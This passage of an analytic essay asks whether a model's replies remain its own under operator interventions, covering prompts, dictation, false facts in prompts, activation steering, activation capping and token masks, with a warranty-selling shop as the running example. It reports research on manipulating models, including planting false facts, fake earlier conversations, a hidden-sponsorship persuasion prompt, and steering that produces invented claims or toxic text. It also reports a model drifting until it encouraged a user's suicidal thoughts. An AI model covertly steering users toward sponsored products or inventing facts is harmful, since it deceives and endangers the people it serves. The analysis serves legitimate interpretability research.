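| System prompt, asking it to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt, "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |

The longer system prompt did better than fine-tuning on both scores, although one might expect fine-tuning to produce the firmer character because it changes the model's weights. The comparison covers only one way of fine-tuning one model, and the project is still in progress, so it doesn't show that prompts generally produce a firmer character than training does.

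The results from the two system prompts fit the view that a model interprets its prompt. Given only the name, GPT-4.1 called itself Voldemort, but it mostly kept its own values until the prompt also told it to answer in character. Training mattered as well. With the longer prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Claude seldom refused to answer the questions about its identity, but it kept answering as the usual assistant.

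But these results also raise the baseline problem again. The first premise refers to "the model's assessment", and a system prompt can change whose assessment that is. If an operator has the model play Voldemort, and Voldemort weighs the reasons and recommends blackmail, the argument seems to imply that the recommendation is the model's own, even though the operator chose the character.

### Dictation

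An operator can use a prompt to write every word of a reply. The shop could tell the model, "If anyone asks about the warranty, repeat this sentence exactly: Yes, everyone should buy it." Because the instruction enters at the earliest point of intervention, the interpretation argument implausibly implies that this reply is more the model's own than one in which a mask forces the first word, "Yes", and the model writes the next fifty words itself.

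Repeating the sentence may be the model's own act even though the opinion about warranties is entirely the shop's. A defender could rightly point out that the model still decides whether to repeat the sentence, and might refuse to repeat a false one, such as that the warranty covers floods when it doesn't. But that decision doesn't make the opinion the model's. Similarly, we don't call a court interpreter a liar for translating a witness's lie, even though the interpreter fully controls the translation.

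The first premise conflates deciding whether to say something with deciding what to say. The model's assessment can determine whether it says something without determining any of the content. Even the power to refuse may rarely make a difference, since the models in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests seldom failed to follow an instruction when no other instruction competed with it.

### False facts

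The shop might instead let the model decide what to recommend, but lie to it about the evidence. The shop writes in the prompt that a third of these washing machines need an expensive repair in their fourth year, when the true figure is one in fifty. The model weighs the cost of the warranty against that risk and recommends buying it. The shop gets the answer it wanted even though the model assessed the reasons properly.

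Models don't automatically accept what a prompt asserts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in the system prompt of the open-weights model Qwen3-8B, ranging from subtle errors to the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada. On simple questions, the model acted on the false fact without mentioning its source only 9% of the time. When it went along with a fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

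The model's activations were consistent with this. The researchers used a *Jacobian lens*, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into the words they point towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. Fine-tuning on documents about thousands of invented facts raised the 9% to as much as 86% for new facts placed in the prompt, and the words for falsehood mostly stopped appearing.

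An untrained model thus seems to treat a false fact in its prompt as a claim it was given rather than as part of its own knowledge. A customer who reads "according to the shop, a third of these machines need a repair" can then discount the shop's word. But the model probably has no knowledge that contradicts a false repair rate for a new washing machine, as it does for a false capital of Canada. The shop could also tell the model not to name its source.

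A long conversation can affect a model more than a bare statement can. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the activations of the open-weights model Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. A short exchange announcing that it was "opposite day" reversed this direction. The reversal might have reflected only which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers found a new direction that stayed correct on opposite day. The new direction still reversed during a role-play about chakras, but only for questions on that topic. The positions of general science questions along it mostly didn't change.

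Replaying a script that another model had written had a similar effect to Gemma's own role-play. A story that the prompt clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a role that the conversation implies. If so, a shop might influence the model more by inserting a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant praised the warranty at length than by inventing a repair rate.

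### A broad brief

An operator can set an aim and leave all the wording to the model, which is the opposite extreme from dictation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with an online bookshop, in which the system prompt instructed the model to "persuade and nudge users to select sponsored products" and never to disclose that some products were sponsored. The model generated its own arguments, and 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% when the books only appeared in the sponsored places of an ordinary search.

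The researchers randomly chose two of the ten books on each page to be sponsored, so the model's preference for those two could not have come from their merits. The model wrote every sentence in their favour and could adapt each one to the reader's tastes, but it was supposed to promote the same two books regardless of any fact about the other eight.

The model is like a lawyer writing a closing speech. The speech is the lawyer's own work, and another lawyer would have written it differently, but the client's plea has already fixed its conclusion. Similarly, a broad prompt gives the model much more control over the text than dictation does, but it may not give the model any more control over the conclusion.

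### What interpretation secures

The five tests separate the three cases:

| Test | Dictated sentence | False repair rate | Brief to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Counterfactual | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Expression | Fails, unless the model usually says much the same | Passes | Passes for style, fails if the model is usually even-handed |
| Control | Passes for the act of repeating, fails for the claim | Passes, given what the model was told | Passes for the arguments, fails for the verdict |
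| Endorsement | Uncertain | Passes until the model learns the true rate | Uncertain |

The model's interpretation of a prompt makes no difference to the source test, and it can't change the result of the counterfactual test once the instruction has changed the reply. Whether the reply expresses the model's usual values depends on the instruction's content. A prompt such as "be honest about the warranty's exclusions" may bring out values the model already has.

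A prompt does have one advantage over a logit edit on endorsement, because it leaves the instruction in the conversation as text and a logit edit does not. When the customer asks, "Do you really think so?", the model can explain that the shop asked for the recommendation. The shop can weaken this advantage by ordering the model to keep quiet, as the bookshop's prompt did.

The main benefit is control, and how much depends on what the instruction leaves open. "Explain the warranty and say whether it suits this customer" leaves both the reasons and the verdict to the model, so the interpretation argument works well for the reply. "Recommend it" leaves only the reasons open, so the verdict counts as the model's only if the model is willing to object or refuse. In Jalal-Kamali's test, Claude Opus 4.7 objected or refused in 25 of 100 cases, and three of the other models never did.

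## Activation steering as an edit to internal states

An operator can steer a model without adding text to its input. To do this, a shop first needs a vector that represents something like recommending a purchase, which it can get from the model itself.

### Making a steering vector

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. The shop collects two sets of texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as a hundred replies that recommend a product and a hundred that advise against it.
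2. It runs the model on every text and records the activation at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the reply.
3. It averages the activations in each set and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector.
4. While the model answers a customer, the shop adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at the same layer, usually at every token.

In symbols,

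$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x) \qquad\qquad h'_t = h_t + \lambda v$$

Here $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets of texts, $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, and $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the customer's conversation. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the model in the opposite direction. Each activation also encodes the product, the tone and much else, but these mostly cancel if the two sets are otherwise alike.

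Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 under the name *activation addition*. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a 2024 paper formalised the version with contrasting sets, and Chen and colleagues extended it in 2025 to character traits, calling the resulting vectors *persona vectors*. The contrasting texts for a persona vector usually come from prompts. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), for example, one set of replies follows the instruction "Respond like a strategic planner" and the other follows "Do not plan or outline". The method has hardly changed since. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026) uses it with strengths from 1 to 8, but takes the vector from one model and adds it to another.

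Most operators would add the steering vector at a middle layer. Adding it after the last layer would differ little from editing the logits, since the only step left is scoring the tokens.

### How strength damages the text

The shop would like to turn $\lambda$ up until every customer hears a recommendation. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested what happens to ordinary prose when an operator does this. They steered thirteen open-weights models as they summarised chats, news and scientific papers, with vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and simple language. In one check, another language model rated 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. These are its average ratings as the steering for simple language grew:

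| Strength $\lambda$ | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

Raising the steering strength above 0.5 made the language little simpler, and at 2 or more the summaries degraded badly. Sentiment, however, did become more positive at the higher strength. On a scale from −1 to 1, the smallest Llama model scored −0.08 with a neutral prompt, 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism, 0.20 with a steering vector at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2.

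As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the vector, such as happy events that the article didn't mention, and then repeated words associated with it. A shop that steers for enthusiasm might therefore get a reply that falsely says the warranty covers flood damage. Nobody at the shop wrote that claim, but the model wouldn't have made it without the vector.

Prompts hardly affected quality, and on larger models they controlled the text about as well as steering did. Combining the two worked best. A prompt and a vector of strength 0.5 shifted the sentiment of Gemma 12B's text as far as a vector of strength about 1.5 did alone.

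Values of $\lambda$ can't be compared directly across vectors, because some vectors are longer than others. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested a vector that made models describe themselves as mere AIs and found that 0.8% of texts were broken at strength 2, 15% at strength 3 and all of them at strength 6.

### Is steering a prompt by other means?

If persona vectors are derived from prompted replies, steering with them might do what a prompt does through a different mechanism. It would then be odd to credit the model for a prompted reply but not for a steered one.

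Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a theory of this kind. They treat the model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am a narcissist", where belief just means the probability that it answers accordingly. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes how likely the concept was to begin with. The two effects add up in the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability for the concept divided by the probability against it:

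$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\lambda + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, $\lambda$ is the steering strength, and $N$ is the number of examples. The researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to each case. The exponent makes each example count for a little less than the one before.

Researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, after showing it up to 128 examples of answers in character. They fitted a formula to predict its answers from the steering strength and the number of examples. At steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's answers at 0.98. It also predicted how many examples would make the model switch to the character at each strength. In this model, then, a given amount of steering had the same effect as some number of examples. The formula holds only for moderate strengths and for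 concepts with two sides, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini.

Maczan's experiment gives an example of a vector that replaces input text. A *chat template* is the set of markers that divides a conversation into turns. When eight open-weights models answered questions about themselves, removing the template reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" from 53% to 36%, and raised the share claiming to feel something from 1% to 15%. Maczan then left the template out and added a vector for disclaimers. With the vector, Llama 3.1 8B included disclaimers in 53% of replies, compared with 33% without the template or vector and 52% with the template. Gemma 2 9B rose from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. A random vector of the same length had little effect on these two models, but it cut disclaimers by 25 percentage points on a third,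 Qwen 2.5 7B. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for that drop.

These results concern what models write. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked at what happens inside. They took a reply that a model had written under a prompt such as "be sycophantic", ran the model over the same reply without the prompt, and subtracted. The difference shows how the prompt changes the activation at each token. It was large at some tokens and almost nothing at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore built a method, *prompt steering replacement* or PSR, that sets the strength for each token from the activation itself:

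$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot h_t + b)\, z$$

The vector $z$ and the numbers $w$ and $b$ come from training on the prompted activations, and $\alpha$ is an overall strength. The results for three traits (evil, sycophantic and given to inventing facts) show how much this helps. The figures are scores out of 100 for how strongly the replies showed the trait, with coherence held at the level that prompting achieved:

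| Model | Difference of means, one layer | PSR, all layers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

In a test on sycophancy, PSR produced activations that, from the tenth layer on, were closer to those under the original prompt than the activations from a reworded prompt with the same meaning were. If two wordings of an instruction count as the same kind of influence, PSR arguably should too. The ordinary steering method left activations further from the prompted ones than unsteered activations were at the layer where it was applied, though later layers partly reversed this.

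PSR copies some instructions badly. On Gemma 2 9B, prompts got the format right in 85.7% of cases, compared with 71.9% for the best version of PSR. A vector for "sections" leaves out the number in an instruction to write three sections.

### Steering a single token

A prompt is also given only once, at the start, whereas ordinary steering adds a vector at every token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried steering only the last token of the prompt, or the first few tokens starting there, with no steering afterward.

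Zhu and Zhu start from *attention*, the mechanism through which a layer uses information from earlier tokens. An attention head assigns each earlier token a weight and takes in its information in proportion to that weight. If an operator changes a token's activation, both its weight and its information change, so the altered token can contribute what it did before plus what an extra prompt word would have contributed. They prove that it can match this combined contribution exactly for one head at one layer, as long as all other activations stay fixed and some change to the token would affect its weight without affecting its information. The match becomes harder to maintain as the prompt gets longer. They don't show that the whole model would behave as it would with the extra word.

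Across four models and five tasks, steering one token often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, with less harm to the models' general ability. It even affected the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning. In one example, the steered model opened with "Sorry" and continued refusing with no further intervention.

Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect of one-token steering lasts because the altered activation stays in the model's memory of the conversation or because the first few words shape the rest of the response. If the first few words are the cause, one-token steering is similar to prefilling "Yes".

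### What a vector leaves out

A shop's system prompt usually contains more than an attitude. It may describe a character at length or list what the warranty covers. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) tested whether a vector could replace such text.

Xu gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that combined a task with a description, several sentences long, of a character such as an engineer or a doctor. Xu used separate prompts to work out how the character and the task each changed the activation, then added the two effects. The sum approximated the real activation well around the first words of the answer. Xu then replaced the description with "As a thoughtful person" and inserted the sum at the last token of the prompt.

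The stored sum didn't bring the character back. Xu compared the probabilities for the next ten tokens with those under the full description, using *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The median was 3.05 with no replacement and 2.84 with the stored sum. Even the exact activation recorded under the full description lowered it only to 2.64, and replacing activations at up to nine layers did no better than replacing them at one.

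In a further test, Xu left the character description in the prompt but subtracted its effect at the last token. Words typical of the character still appeared in 15 of 24 replies, compared with 16 of 24 when nothing was subtracted. When Xu deleted the description, they appeared in one reply. The model evidently kept drawing on the text of the description as it wrote, and a single altered activation couldn't replace that text.

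This may be compatible with the success of one-token steering, because Xu's goal was much more demanding. Zhu and Zhu wanted a broad tendency, such as politeness or refusal, while Xu wanted the model's exact word probabilities under a particular long description. PSR also steers at every token of the reply, so it doesn't rely on one altered activation. A vector may be able to replace a prompt such as "be keen on the warranty", but it is unlikely to replace "the warranty costs $89, lasts three years and excludes floods", because the model needs to look those details up.

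### States that no prompt can reach

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, make a more general case against treating steering as a kind of prompt. They prove that, with probability 1, a steered activation is one that no prompt could produce.

The proof uses a counting argument. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts are countable, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. Prompts can therefore reach only a countable set of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves nearly all of the space out of their reach.

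To show that steering lands in a hole, they take a steered activation from one prompt and an ordinary activation $r'$ from another, and write the squared distance between them as a function of the model's weights $\Theta$:

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert\, r'(\Theta) - \left(r(\Theta) + v(\Theta)\right) \rVert^2$$

In models built from sufficiently smooth functions, $g$ is *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random weights have probability zero of falling in. To rule out the first case, the researchers construct one choice of weights for which $g$ isn't zero.

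They prove this for three kinds of vector. A random vector almost surely leads to no match, and the same is true of a vector from the usual difference of means. An operator could deliberately choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the two sequences of activations then almost surely differ at the next.

The proof assumes that the weights start out random in the ordinary way and go through a finite number of training steps. Each contrast set needs at least two texts, and the texts can't all share a length or have the same token in the same place. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, although computers round them. The researchers leave open when rounding could produce a match and how close a prompt could get to a steered activation.

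They also searched for matching prompts on three small models with up to about a billion parameters. One search tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. When they accepted the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

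Adding examples of steered replies to the prompt, up to 64, could eventually produce similar behaviour, but the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. When Llama-3.2-1B was told to copy out a steered reply, it did so word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

Mishra and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the belief account's implication that prompts and steering work in the same way. The two results are compatible, though, because the formula from Bigelow and colleagues predicts how often a model gives a certain answer, and different activations can lead to the same answer.

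### Does it matter that no prompt gets there?

One could use the theorem to argue that what a steered model writes is the operator's. The argument would be that a model's own states are the ones it reaches by processing text, and steering puts it in a state that no text produces. Mishra and colleagues don't argue this, since they are asking whether success at steering a model shows that users could get the same behaviour with a prompt. But they compare steering to a device that moves a muscle by outside stimulation, which suggests a similar argument.

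The argument proves too much, because the theorem does not depend on the length of the vector. Suppose the shop adds a random vector so small that the probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Depends" stay at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to the tenth decimal place. The model is now almost surely in a state that no prompt can produce, so by this argument the shop counts as having written every word of a reply that it has done nothing to change.

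Even without an operator's edit, a model's activations probably sometimes match no prompt exactly. Mishra and colleagues note that activations come out slightly different when a computer processes several inputs together, which is why their search had to accept near matches. If a reply were the model's own only when its activations exactly matched some prompt, the model would probably stop writing its own replies whenever the computer processed its input with others.

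A reply can also come from a state that a prompt can reach without being the model's own. When the researchers had the model copy a steered reply, the copy came from such a state, but the model was only taking dictation. It had chosen the words when it wrote the steered original.

A better argument would appeal to distance instead of reachability. The steered activations in the search stayed far from the activations of every token in the vocabulary. Training has shaped the later layers to work on activations that text produces, so the further a vector moves the model from those, the less the result may reflect anything the model learned to do. Braun and colleagues blame the broken summaries at high strengths on this. But distance then matters because of its effect on the writing, so the argument gives no reason to object to a vector at strength 0.5 that leaves the prose fluent and the facts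 accurate, even though no prompt could produce the resulting state.

### The shop's vector and the five tests

Suppose the shop steers at a moderate strength and the model writes "Yes, for a machine you use every day the warranty is worth having."

The reply passes the source test because the model's weights computed it and the vector is an average of the model's own activations on other texts. If the shop takes the vector from a different model, the second reason no longer applies, but the original model's weights still turn the altered activations into words.

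On the counterfactual test, the result depends on how far the vector moved the odds, as it did with a logit edit.

The expression test depends on what the vector strengthens. A vector for candour could bring out something the model shows in most of its conversations, while a vector for salesmanship might not. In Braun and colleagues' work with a toxicity vector, Llama 8B's summaries stayed non-toxic at strengths up to 2, and at higher strengths the model produced loops of toxic words more often than readable toxic prose. This suggests that it may be hard to get fluent text with a vector alone from a model that is strongly disposed against writing it. However, combining the vector with a prompt for toxic language did produce such text without a complete collapse in quality, so the disposition offers limited protection.

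Control is where steering differs most from a prompt. A model can decline an instruction or object to it. It can't decline a vector, because nothing in the conversation mentions one. But the model may still respond to everything else. If the sum in the belief account holds for the shop, the vector adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a recommendation, and the customer's reasons add or subtract their own amounts. Suppose the customer mentions a free ten-year guarantee, and that this takes 4 off the log-odds:

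| Steering adds | Chance of "Yes" | Chance once the customer mentions the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | less than 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 8 | above 0.99 | 0.93 |

With the weaker vector, the advice changes when it should, and the reply arguably passes the control test. With the stronger one, the model is still receptive to the guarantee, since its odds move by the same 4, but it rarely reacts. The difference between the two vectors is a matter of degree, unlike the choice between four places to intervene. Both vectors would fail under Fischer and Ravizza's historical condition.

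The endorsement test is unreliable here because the vector is normally still on when the customer asks, "Do you really think so?", and a vector can greatly change a model's account of itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Any avowal the model makes while steered is also steered text. The shop could make the test fairer by switching the vector off before asking, although whether a model can notice that someone has steered it is a separate question.

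### Steering a model back to its usual character

The vector that sent Qwen to São Paulo can also run the other way, and then steering looks much less like an intrusion.

The Assistant Axis tracks how close a model is to its default character. To find it, Lu and colleagues had three open-weights models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average across the roles. The researchers then ran long conversations between the models and simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

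To prevent this, the researchers set a floor under the model's position, a method they call *activation capping*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is the floor. If the floor is 10 and the activation is at 12, the formula changes nothing. If the activation is at 7, the formula adds $3v$ and brings it up to 10. Applying the formula to eight layers of Qwen 3 32B and sixteen of Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful character, without lowering scores on four tests of general ability.

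A capped reply fails the counterfactual test wherever the floor changed it, since the model would otherwise have written something else. Yet it does better on the expression test than the reply it replaced, at least if the default assistant is the standard. The assistant would probably also disown the encouragement it gave to the distressed user. So an operator can edit the middle layers to create a state that no prompt could produce, and get text that is more characteristic of the model than what it would have written without the edit.

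Calling this a restoration requires some care, because the cap probably edits some replies that hadn't drifted. The researchers set the floor at about the assistant's average position, and ordinary replies often fall a little below it.

The other reason is that drift can be a response to what the user asked for. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, and requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved it. When a novelist asks for a rougher, more ironic paragraph and the model stops sounding like an assistant, it is doing what the novelist wanted. A cap that prevents this makes the reply more typical of the assistant but less responsive to the novelist. Whether that is a gain in ownership depends again on the baseline problem. Someone who thinks the network has no privileged character will see the cap as the operator's choice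 of one character over the rest.

Lu and colleagues also tried a different vector, the direction along which the roles varied most. In the middle layer, it could be as much as about 45 degrees away from the Assistant Axis, and it worked about as well. Because several vectors can have the same effect, it is hard to say what any one of them means. A customer who saw the shop's system prompt could read "recommend it" and know what the shop had asked for, but one who saw the vector would have a list of several thousand numbers and would have to watch the model to find out what the vector did. If two shops used different vectors but their assistants gave every customer the same advice, it would be strange to call one shop's replies more the model's own than the other's.

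## Logit edits and token masks as changes to output probabilities

The model's last layer produces a list of scores, which are its only contribution to choosing the next token. An operator can edit these scores without a steering vector and use simple algebra to calculate exactly how the edit changes the next token's probabilities.

### From an edit to a mask

The *odds* of a token are its probability divided by the probability of everything else. In terms of logits, they are

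$$\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \neq i} e^{z_j}}$$

Adding a number $b$ to $z_i$ multiplies the top by $e^b$ and leaves the bottom unchanged. A logit edit therefore multiplies a token's odds by $e^b$, and its new probability is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^b}{1 - p_i + p_i\,e^b}$$

Adding 3 to the logit of "Yes" in the washing-machine conversation multiplies its odds by $e^3$, or about 20. The odds go from 1:4 to about 5:1, which raises its probability to 0.83. The probabilities of the other openings all shrink by the same factor, so "No" is still seven times as likely as "Depends".

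If $b$ is negative and the shop keeps lowering it, $e^b$ approaches zero and the token drops out of the sum. In the limit, the edit becomes a token mask. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write a mask as an edit that adds 0 to the logit of every allowed token and −∞ to all the others. The softmax then rescales what is left:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in A} p_j} \;\text{ if } i \in A, \qquad q_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

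$A$ is the set of allowed tokens, and the denominator is the *feasible mass*, the total probability the model assigned to those tokens before masking. If the shop forbids only "No", the feasible mass is 0.30, and the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.20 to 0.67 although its logit is unchanged.

A finite logit edit may not suppress a token that the model strongly favors. Suppose the shop subtracts 5 from the logit of "No". For the washing machine, this cuts the probability of "No" from 0.70 to about 0.015. Another customer asks whether the warranty covers a machine bought from a different shop, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9999. The same edit only lowers this to about 0.985, so this customer will very likely still get the right answer. A mask would remove "No" in both conversations.

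Programmers use masks to rule out mistakes that prompting, fine-tuning or reweighting can only make rarer. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models for code in TileLang, a little-used programming language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeatedly wrote `T.Buffer`, which belongs to a related language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`. A mask makes this mistake impossible, though the researchers note that the guarantee covers "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

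However, a finite edit can be so large that it works like a mask in practice. The lowest value that OpenAI accepts, −100, multiplies a token's odds by about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. To have an even chance, the token would need to lead its rivals by about 100 logits before the edit. In the shop's example, "No" leads "Yes" by 1.26. OpenAI still says only that −100 "strongly discourages" a token.

Algebraically, a mask differs in kind from a finite logit edit, but in practice the difference is one of degree. A finite edit works as a mask if it exceeds any lead that the model's logits actually reach. With an edit of −5, a strong enough reason can still produce a "No", but at −100 probably none can.

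### Masking is not conditioning

Most masks enforce a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which complete texts are valid. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) calls an unfinished text *viable* if some continuation would make it valid. A correct mask allows exactly the tokens that keep the text viable.

This rule looks ahead only to ask whether a valid ending is possible. It ignores how likely the model is to write one. Suppose the shop requires every reply to end with the name of one of its warranty plans, and a customer asks about cover for a laptop:

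| Opening | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| B: "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.86 |

Both openings can lead to a valid reply, so the mask allows both and leaves the probability of "Yes" at 0.4. But a model that has written "No, laptops like this rarely fail" would normally stop there, and the mask prevents it from stopping until it has named a plan.

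The alternative is *conditioning*, which means asking what the model would write given that the reply is valid. The shop could let the model write 100 replies freely and throw away those that don't end with a plan. It would keep 6 of the 60 replies that begin with "No" and 36 of the 40 that begin with "Yes". "Yes" therefore opens 36 of the 42 valid replies, a share of about 0.86.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the general rule. If $\alpha$ is the constraint and $x_i$ the next token, then

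$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \alpha) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \cdot p(\alpha \mid x_{\leq i})$$

The last factor is the chance that the model, without the mask, would go on to satisfy the constraint after writing that token. A mask replaces this factor with 1 if it is above zero and with 0 otherwise. Masking and conditioning give the same probabilities when the factor is the same for every allowed token, and Alpay and Senturk prove bounds on how far they can diverge when it varies.

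The gap can be large, as in an example that Özgü and colleagues adapt from earlier work. A valid output has five binary digits and can begin with 0 only if all five are 0, which leaves 17 valid strings. If a model gives every five-digit binary string equal probability, 00000 should make up one in 17 of its valid outputs. With a mask, the model produces 00000 half the time, because its first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces the rest to be 0.

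Masks can also lead a model to write the opposite of what it would have written without them. In an example from *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), a model would most likely write "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The model picks "real", the most likely of the remaining words, and ends up with "real disaster", although the grammar also allowed "major success".

### Correcting the bias

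Exact conditioning is usually impractical because it requires summing the probabilities of all possible continuations. Özgü and colleagues instead estimate the missing factor with a method called SHIM.

SHIM first has the language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask and records which ones are valid. It then trains a small statistical model to predict the chance that an output will be valid, based on the candidate token and the grammar software's record of where the text stands. While the language model writes, SHIM adds the logarithm of this predicted chance to the logit of each allowed token. This correction is a logit edit that changes with the text so far.

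In a test with Mistral 7B on a formal logic task, the simpler version of SHIM came closer than masking to the conditioned distribution for 12 of 14 grammars. Its average KL divergence from that distribution was roughly a quarter of masking's. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a method that corrects the bias by repeated sampling. It did better than masking on three of four database queries and worse on the fourth, the only one that combined two tables.

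For the laptop, a perfect correction would add $\ln 0.1$ to the logit of "No" and $\ln 0.9$ to the logit of "Yes", which raises "Yes" by about 2.2 relative to "No". A shop that only wanted to sell more warranties might choose a similar adjustment.

### Which answer is closer to the model's own

A conditioned reply has a good claim to be the model's own, because the model could have written all of it without a mask and the shop only selected it. The shop is like a newspaper editor who prints only the readers' letters that end by praising the paper. Each letter is entirely its writer's work, even though the page as a whole misrepresents the readers. Masking is more like making a reader keep writing until the letter praises the paper.

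But conditioning distorts the model's verdict more than the mask does. The model would advise against laptop cover 60% of the time, and the mask preserves that figure, while conditioning reduces it to 14%. A customer therefore learns more about the model's view of laptop cover from the first word of a masked reply. Conditioning is closer to the model's own answer if "answer" means the complete reply, which seems the more natural reading, but it can badly misrepresent the model's opinion.

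Both methods also use probabilities from a model whose prompt doesn't mention the constraint. If the shop instructed the model to end by naming a plan, it might write "No, but if you want cover anyway, the cheapest plan is Basic." If this raised the chance of a valid ending after "No" from 0.1 to 0.9, masking and conditioning would both give "Yes" a probability of 0.4, provided that the instruction didn't change the opening probabilities. Explaining the constraint in the prompt could therefore preserve more of the model's authorship than correcting the output probabilities more accurately.

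Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found results consistent with this in eleven open models. The performance loss that masks appeared to cause came largely from differences in the prompts and output formats being compared, and much less from the masking.

Tuccio and colleagues instead train the model to prefer text that fits the grammar. This improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over plain masking, but it also changes the weights, so the operator then has a different model with a different baseline.

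### Where steering becomes a logit edit

A model computes its logits by multiplying the final activation by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If an operator adds $\alpha v$ to the activation just before this step, the logits change by

$$\Delta z = \alpha\, v\, W_U$$

Each token's logit rises or falls according to how well $v$ lines up with that token's vector, so steering at this point is a logit edit to the whole vocabulary. The change can vary somewhat because many models rescale the activation just before computing the logits.

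*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a vector trained at the last layer of a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, aligned most closely with tokens such as "To" and "So", which often open a line of working. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors at most earlier layers shifted the final activation in a similar way, but the last-layer vector shifted it differently.

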